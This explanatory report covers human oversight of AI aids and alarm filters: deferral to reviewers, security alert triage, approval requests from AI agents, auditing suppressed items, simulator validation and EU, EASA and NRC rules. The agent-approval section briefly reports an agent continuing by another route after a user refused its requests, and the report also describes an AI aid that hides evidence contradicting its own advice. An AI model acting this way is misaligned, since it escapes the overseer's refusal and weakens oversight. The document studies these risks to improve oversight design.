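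Even a fixed limit on workload is a simplification, because people get slower and less accurate as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. In this model, each case sent to the reviewer affects how well they handle later ones, so it may be better to leave a moderately doubtful case to the AI if a harder one is likely to follow. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) similarly argues that software should measure its operators' load when it routes cases, instead of treating them as tireless.

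Every case sent for review lengthens the wait for the others, and the wait grows quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average and cases arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 minutes at eight cases an hour and 25 minutes at ten. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, compares the wait for review with the time in which an action can still be undone. If that time is 15 minutes, a reviewer with a 25-minute queue offers little protection. The organisation then has to add staff, send the reviewer fewer cases or block that kind of action. When nobody can review a case in time, the design requires the system to treat the action as denied. This works for deleting files, where waiting does little harm, but it could be the wrong default for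 an overloaded power line, where doing nothing may also cause damage.

### Security alerts with a simulated analyst

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks, often receive more than 10,000 alerts a day. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested a system that decides which alerts a person should check (*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, 2025). Four classifiers together give each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. A second program then either accepts that priority or sends the alert to an analyst, and learns from the analyst's answer. The system stores each answer and applies it to identical alerts.

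The researchers ran the system for 12 simulated weeks on each of two public datasets of network traffic, with about 400 alerts an hour. The only analyst was simulated. It always gave the correct answer from the dataset, never got tired, and had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. Reviewing a critical alert took 4.5 minutes, and a normal one took 1 minute.

They compared it with three alternatives. One was the classifiers alone, and another sent an alert to the analyst unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed. The last was the learning program without the classifiers' priorities. The analyst's time ran out before it had dealt with most alerts, which left 84 to 94 percent of them with no priority at all. These are the numbers of critical alerts to which the other methods gave the wrong priority:

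| Method | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CICIDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 1,344 | 21 |
| Deferral when classifiers disagree | 1,154 | 21 |
| Deferral learned from feedback | 197 | 0 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks because, on CICIDS2017, the analyst's time ran out so often that the learned system processed only 63 percent of critical alerts and 10 percent of all alerts. The rest kept the priorities the classifiers had given them, including the wrong ones. The result on UNSW-NB15 is more convincing because the system processed almost all of the critical alerts.

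The researchers' choice of rewards also limits what the system can learn. It gained 9 points for sending the analyst a critical alert the classifiers had misjudged, and lost 5 for sending one they had judged correctly. If each alert is considered separately, a review is worthwhile only when the chance that the alert is a misjudged critical one is above about 36 percent. An alert like output B, with a 2 percent chance of a disastrous error, would never reach the analyst. Jalalvand and colleagues treat the rewards as adjustable, and a centre worried about rare disasters would need to change them.

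Real analysts make mistakes, which this system would store and repeat. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which real workers took over customer-service chats from an AI agent. Staff who stepped in early, on their own initiative, resolved customers' problems and partly repaired their mood. When the software passed on a chat only after the customer had become upset, staff were much less able to put things right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the workers may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue. But it suggests that overseers should be free to open any case, and that an alert triggered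 by visible trouble may come too late.

### Choosing which part of a case to check

An overseer doesn't always have to review a whole case. Tan and colleagues divided the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and asked which ones a person should judge if an AI had already scored them all. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

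(relevance to the final decision)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI can't predict)

The second part, how much a person's judgement would add, differs from the size of the AI's error. Suppose people would give three papers 4, 5 and 6 for originality. If an AI gives them 6, 7 and 8, every score is 2 points too high, and a computer can correct them by subtracting 2 without a person's help. If the AI gives all three papers a 7, its scores are also 2 points too high on average, but nobody can tell from them which paper is more original, so a person's judgement adds a lot.

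The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 conference papers by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the average error was about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects cut it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 with human judgements on all ten. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree worked less well. Choosing by relevance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

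The best rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance. A fixed checklist would have done just as well, and it would let a designer keep the same items in the same place.

In this retrospective test, a language model extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviewers, so the results are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone decided better or faster.

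The rule never selected ethics, because only 1.6 to 3.8 percent of reviews discussed it, too little variation for the computer to learn from. Any ranking learned from past cases can similarly overlook a rare but serious problem. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which aspects a person must always judge. In their tests, adding ethics to the list hardly affected accuracy.

### When the adviser is also the filter

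If the same AI gives advice and chooses the evidence that the overseer sees, one mistake can both produce bad advice and hide the data that would expose it. Suppose a hospital's AI aid attributes a patient's low blood pressure to dehydration and recommends fluids. It displays the readings relevant to dehydration but leaves out a scan that suggests heart failure, which extra fluid could make worse. The doctor sees advice and evidence that agree, and has no reason to look further. Horvitz and Barry's minimal sufficient set of readings carries the same risk.

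In another invented example, an aid gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. The overseer notices 80 percent of the errors when the contrary evidence is on the screen, and none when it isn't.

| Who chooses the evidence | Errors with the contrary evidence hidden | Errors the overseer sees but misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate filter that hides it in 10% of the wrong cases | 5 | 9 | 14 |
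| The aid itself, hiding it in 90% of the wrong cases | 45 | 1 | 46 |

In the second row, the overseer catches only four of the 50 errors. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because in the other 950 cases the aid's selection supports correct advice and saves time.

An independent filter reduces the risk, but using a second model doesn't guarantee independence. In Jalalvand and colleagues' test on CICIDS2017, the classifiers alone labelled 21 critical alerts as normal. Sending alerts to the analyst when the classifiers disagreed didn't reduce that number, probably because at least three of the four classifiers had made the same mistake. Models trained on the same data can easily miss the same things. A better filter would use different data or a different method, and choose what to show without knowing the aid's conclusion. Even a simple rule, such as always displaying a patient's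 allergies and latest scans, may be more independent than a second language model.

Random samples of unflagged cases can reveal mistakes that no signal picks up. Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random fraction of cases to catch such mistakes, since AI errors tend to repeat across cases in a way that individual people's errors don't. The reviewer has to see the complete data, because the filter would hide the same evidence again. Sampling rarely helps in any particular emergency, however. If overseers check one in every 100 unflagged outputs, they have a 99 percent chance of missing a given error. Sampling helps later, when developers use the findings to repair the aid or the filter.

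Direct access to raw data lets an overseer check a suspicion immediately, but it doesn't help an overseer who suspects nothing. Checking also takes time, which an operator with 30 seconds may not have. For urgent decisions, the most useful protection is probably to keep a small set of readings on the screen whatever the aid concludes, with the rest one step away. This recommendation is based on how filters have failed, and none of the experiments described here tested it with overseers working against a deadline.

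### What overseers need on the screen

Operators of large networks work with scattered information. According to Mussi and colleagues, power grid engineers search for remedies by hand and test them in simulators, while air traffic supervisors decide how to divide the airspace without a tool that gathers the relevant information. Mussi and colleagues want AI to reduce the number of screens without making the system less transparent or taking control away from the operator.

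For railways, researchers and network operators propose an assistant that can either suggest a new timetable after a breakdown for the dispatcher to check, or check one that the dispatcher suggests. The second arrangement lets the dispatcher use the AI without starting from its answer. They also suggest combining ecological displays with a method for planning when each kind of information is needed. The article includes no trial of these proposals.

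The experts who checked the AI's grading wanted a clear role, an understanding of what the AI was good and bad at, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Some preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, which fits the review score. Others preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep people motivated but is a poor way to find serious errors.

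An interface can also filter the overseer's actions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people videos of a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble and gave them up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. For some participants, an AI greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe.

Removing two or four wrong options didn't make participants significantly more accurate. Only those left with a single option were more accurate, and they also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The AI never removed the correct action when there was one, so the experiment shows the benefit of a perfect filter. A real filter could grey out the only safe action, and an overseer left with one button could only press it or refuse. Participants very rarely refused. If the software is reliable enough to leave only one option, it is unclear what the overseer adds.

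### Approval requests from AI agents

Many ordinary computer users now face the overseer's problem when they use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs. An agent may ask permission before each risky step, and a long task can involve hundreds of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a routine-looking installation script doesn't show what the script contains.

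*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products showed only a single raw command. Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces the number of requests and gives more context. Others let a language model approve actions in the user's place, but users may have little or no control over how that model decides, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). If that model resembles the agent's model, the two may also make the same mistakes.

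*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort an agent's requests by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks the user about the rest. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests and the user has 33 minutes for them, or about ten seconds each. If the software settles 182, the user has almost two minutes for each of the other 18. The gain depends on correct sorting, because the user never sees a harmful action that the software allows.

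Judging each action separately can also miss harm that comes from combining actions. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, and use both permissions to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside that action. A request to send the email would therefore be more useful if it showed where the attachment came from.

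Past approvals are a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Software that learned from those approvals would ask less and less often, and could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. The study suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, and carry a stronger warning when it can't.

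A refusal may not resolve the overseer's concern either. One practitioner refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route, but couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The next request after a refusal should therefore rank higher in the queue, even if it looks harmless by itself, and appear alongside the refused request.

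## How can a filter be shown to be safe before and during use?

A hospital or control room that installs a filter soon learns how many alerts it removes and whether staff like it, but neither shows that anyone makes better decisions. A filter could remove every alert by hiding the important ones too, and staff at Guam got rid of nuisance warnings by blocking nearly all warnings. Users' approval is also limited evidence, because they can't complain about a missing item if they don't know it existed. At Halden, most operators preferred the heaviest alarm processing, although it hardly affected their performance.

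### Measures that come closer

A useful test measures what operators do and what they know.

| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Whether the operator did what experts had agreed was right | Lucky guesses |
| Time to action | Time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the right action | Operators who never act correctly |
| Critical items missed | Decisive items that the operator never saw or used | Whether the miss changed the outcome |
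| Situation awareness | Correct answers about the system when its display goes blank | How fast the operator could have looked up the answer |
| Recovery | Whether and how soon the operator notices that the filter is wrong | Filter errors that the test left out |

Before the test, experts should decide which actions are right and which items are decisive, without knowing what the filter will hide. Developers should also examine individual times, not only the average. Suppose ten crews each take 60 seconds without a filter. With it, nine take 40 seconds and one takes 140. The average falls to 50 seconds, but if the plant's time limit is 90 seconds, one crew now misses it, whereas all ten met it without the filter.

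The best-known way to measure awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Experimenters freeze a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask the operator about the present state ("Which pumps are running?"), its meaning ("Is the tank losing water?") and the near future ("Will it be empty in five minutes?"). They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

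Questions like these can detect a loss of situation awareness that other scores miss, as they did in the outdoor trial of Honeywell's radio scheduler. But SAGAT also tests memory, and an operator may know exactly where to find a reading without having memorised it. A related method leaves the screens on and measures how quickly the operator answers.

### A test that could expose a bad filter

Tests should compare how operators handle the same simulated emergencies with and without the filter. A crew will recognise a scenario the second time, so half the crews can do scenario A with the filter and scenario B without it, while the other half do the reverse. The fault should keep getting worse while operators read, so that the time pressure is as severe as in a real emergency.

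In some trials, the filter should hide the decisive item. Crews also need to face the same scenarios with the full display, since they might have missed the item there too. In a hypothetical example, crews handle 80 percent of emergencies correctly without the filter, 90 percent when the filter works and 30 percent when it hides the decisive item. The filter then helps overall only if it hides that item in fewer than one in six emergencies.

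These trials are hard to run realistically. If the filter fails in every third scenario, operators learn to distrust it and check more than they would at work. A single failure after a long run of good performance is closer to real use, but each crew can be surprised only once. If 12 crews each face one such failure and all of them recover, the share of crews that would not recover could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

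Trials should also give operators enough practice to get used to the aid. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish an aid's immediate effect, when someone first uses it, from its habituation effect, the further change after repeated use. If an aid at first adds 10 points to a decision score and habituation then subtracts 15, experienced users score 5 points lower than people without the aid, even though a short trial would have found a benefit.

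Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost an aid with people who never had it. For a filter, this would show how well operators cope with the full stream of alarms when the filter breaks down. To measure all these effects, they propose giving some people the aid throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose it at different times. Many trials instead switch the aid on and off at random from case to case, which can give the wrong answer because earlier advice may have changed how people decide without it. The design is for aids that recommend a single decision, but people could adapt to a filter in the same ways.

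### Replaying past incidents

Engineers can run recordings of past emergencies through a filter and check whether the decisive item would have appeared in time, much as investigators did after the Guam crash. The people who write the filter's rules should not see all the recordings beforehand, or they may write rules that work for those incidents but few others.

A filter that shows the decisive item in all of 40 recordings could still hide it in up to 7 percent of similar incidents. Recordings may also be incomplete, as they were for Qantas Flight 32.

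Incident files mostly contain emergencies that people handled badly with the old display. They leave out the days when an operator noticed a minor message and prevented trouble. A filter might hide that kind of message, so engineers should also replay near misses and cases where an operator caught a problem early. Even then, a replay shows only what would have been on the screen. Operators who saw a different screen might have acted differently, which would have changed the later readings.

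### Predicting how long operators will take

A model of the operator can estimate some times before anyone builds a simulator trial. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, predict how long a person needs for one step on a digital control screen:

time = k₁N(1 + S) + k₂S + k₃ + k₄ log₂(D/50 + 1) + k₅SN

N is the number of elements on the screen, S is the share of pairs of elements with similar names, and D is the distance the cursor has to travel, in pixels. The first term is the time for visual search, the second is the time to tell similar names apart, and the next two are the time to move the mouse. The last term adds time for repeated searching when a crowded screen also has confusing names. The researchers estimated the k values separately for students and experienced operators, and for easy, moderate and hard steps.

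Participants checked readings against a written procedure in a simulated nuclear control room. The researchers fitted the model to 70 percent of the 548 trials they kept and tested it on the rest. Its predicted step times were off by 3.17 seconds on average and had a correlation of 0.66 with the observed times. The error was more than 5 seconds on 14 of 69 steps. The model predicted 17.5 seconds for one step that took operators 25.5 seconds.

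That accuracy may be enough to reject a design that needs two minutes of work in a one-minute emergency, but probably not to judge a filter. With the published k values for experienced operators on hard steps, the model predicts that a typical step on a screen with 13 elements takes about 12 seconds, mostly for moving the mouse. Cutting the screen to seven elements saves only about 0.7 seconds, far less than the model's average error. For students, it saves about 2.4 seconds. Some errors would cancel when comparing two screens, but the validation didn't test whether the model predicts these savings correctly.

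The data also came only from successful trials in which people followed a procedure, so the model can't predict how long an operator would take to notice that something is missing and look for it.

### Auditing what the filter holds back

Once a filter is in use, reviewers can check a random sample of the items it suppressed. Suppose they check 3,000 and find nothing important. If a share p of all suppressed items were important, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so 0.1 percent is the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives about the same limit.

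A limit of 0.1 percent sounds reassuring, but if the filter suppresses 10,000 items a day, it allows up to about ten important ones every day. The true number may be zero. The sample just can't establish that. Ruling out lower rates soon takes an enormous amount of checking:

| Rate of important hidden items to rule out | Clean sample needed | Review time at 10 seconds an item |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 a day | 3,000 | 8 hours |
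| More than 1 a day | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| More than 1 a month | 900,000 | 2,500 hours |
| More than 1 a year | About 11 million | About 30,000 hours |

The third row amounts to checking everything the filter suppressed in three months. If reviewers find one important item among the 3,000, the upper limit rises to about 16 a day. If they find none but would recognise only 80 percent of important items, the limit is about 12 a day.

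The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the conditions that matter. If a filter makes mistakes only during alarm floods, and the plant has one flood every few months, a sample from an ordinary week would contain none of those mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling more heavily when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

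### Testing for rare, grave events

Checking a random sample of suppressed items works least well for the rare events people worry about most. If one kind of fire breaks out once in ten years, the sample will almost certainly contain no sign of it, even if the filter would hide the decisive alarm every time.

Engineers can learn much more from the same number of checks by feeding simulated fires into the filter, because every check then involves the dangerous event. If the filter shows the decisive alarm in all 3,000 simulated fires, they can be 95 percent confident that it would hide that alarm in fewer than 0.1 percent of such fires. With one fire every ten years, that means less than one hidden alarm in 10,000 years. But 3,000 near-copies of one fire provide little more evidence than a single test, and the result doesn't apply to a fire that nobody thought to simulate. For known dangers,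 designers can also exempt the decisive alarms from suppression.

Planted errors can test the people as well as the software. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that airport security staff examine. Staff find out immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The method keeps them attentive when real threats are rare and measures their catch rate under working conditions.

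An organisation could similarly plant wrong recommendations among an AI aid's outputs to measure how often overseers catch them. If overseers caught 48 of 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 68 and 88 percent. The software would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone could act on it, so a control room should run the test in a simulator and not on a live plant. Frequent planted errors may make people more watchful than usual, and the catch rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

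### What the rules ask for

EU law, European aviation guidance and American nuclear guidance all cover people who supervise automated systems. None of them requires measuring what share of the system's errors these people catch in the time they have, although the nuclear guidance comes close.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include safety components in electricity and water supply, and software that ranks emergency patients. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a minimum catch rate or a timed test, though a developer might need such evidence to show that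 oversight is "effective".

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The EDPS paper, which offers no legal interpretation, explains why a right to intervene may achieve little. One mistaken assumption it describes is that people who are allowed to overrule a system are able to do so. Polish employment offices, for example, used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

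Explanations do not necessarily improve oversight. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS also warns that a system may not hand over control in an unusual case, because it may not detect that the case is unusual.

The EDPS recommends giving overseers enough time and having outside auditors check whether they rely too much on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk system's recommendations 95 percent of the time. As with doctors' override rates, that figure alone can't show whether they used their own judgement, so an auditor also needs to know which recommendations were wrong. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, officers who overrule exactly those 50 agree with it 95 percent of the time, but so do officers who accept all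 50 errors and overrule 50 correct recommendations.

A second reviewer can help catch errors, especially one who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. If each misses 20 percent of errors independently, both miss only 4 percent. But if a filter has removed the same evidence from both reviewers' screens, they will tend to miss the same errors.

EASA pays more attention to timing. In the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024, it asks designers to let users check or veto certain AI decisions, with enough time to do so given how much they have to read and how critical the action is. If an AI replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the new procedure should be at least as effective as the old one. EASA also asks for rigorous user testing and for monitoring after the system enters service.

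One of EASA's objectives is that the AI should detect when a user is making a poor decision in a time-critical situation and warn them early enough to act. But the human-factors objectives don't require measuring how often hurried users catch the AI's mistakes.

EASA is still turning this guidance into rules. It proposed general specifications in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. These indicators could include a catch rate, but EASA's description doesn't mention one. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that putting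 a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which trained crews work through emergencies in a realistic simulator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects applicants to run these tests, called integrated system validation, under its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which it uses to review plans for new or modified control rooms. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method. Applicants fix the pass criteria beforehand, and the tests have to show that crews can complete important tasks in the time available, including when some control room equipment fails.

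NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000) also supports letting operators find what a filter has held back. It concludes that they need access to suppressed alarms and information that helps them confirm whether an alarm is valid.

This kind of validation would show whether crews catch a filter's errors in time only if the scenarios include such errors. Crews will quickly notice a blank alarm screen, but it is much harder to detect a filter that hides one decisive alarm while seeming to work normally. An applicant who tests only the blank screen will therefore learn little about the more dangerous failure.
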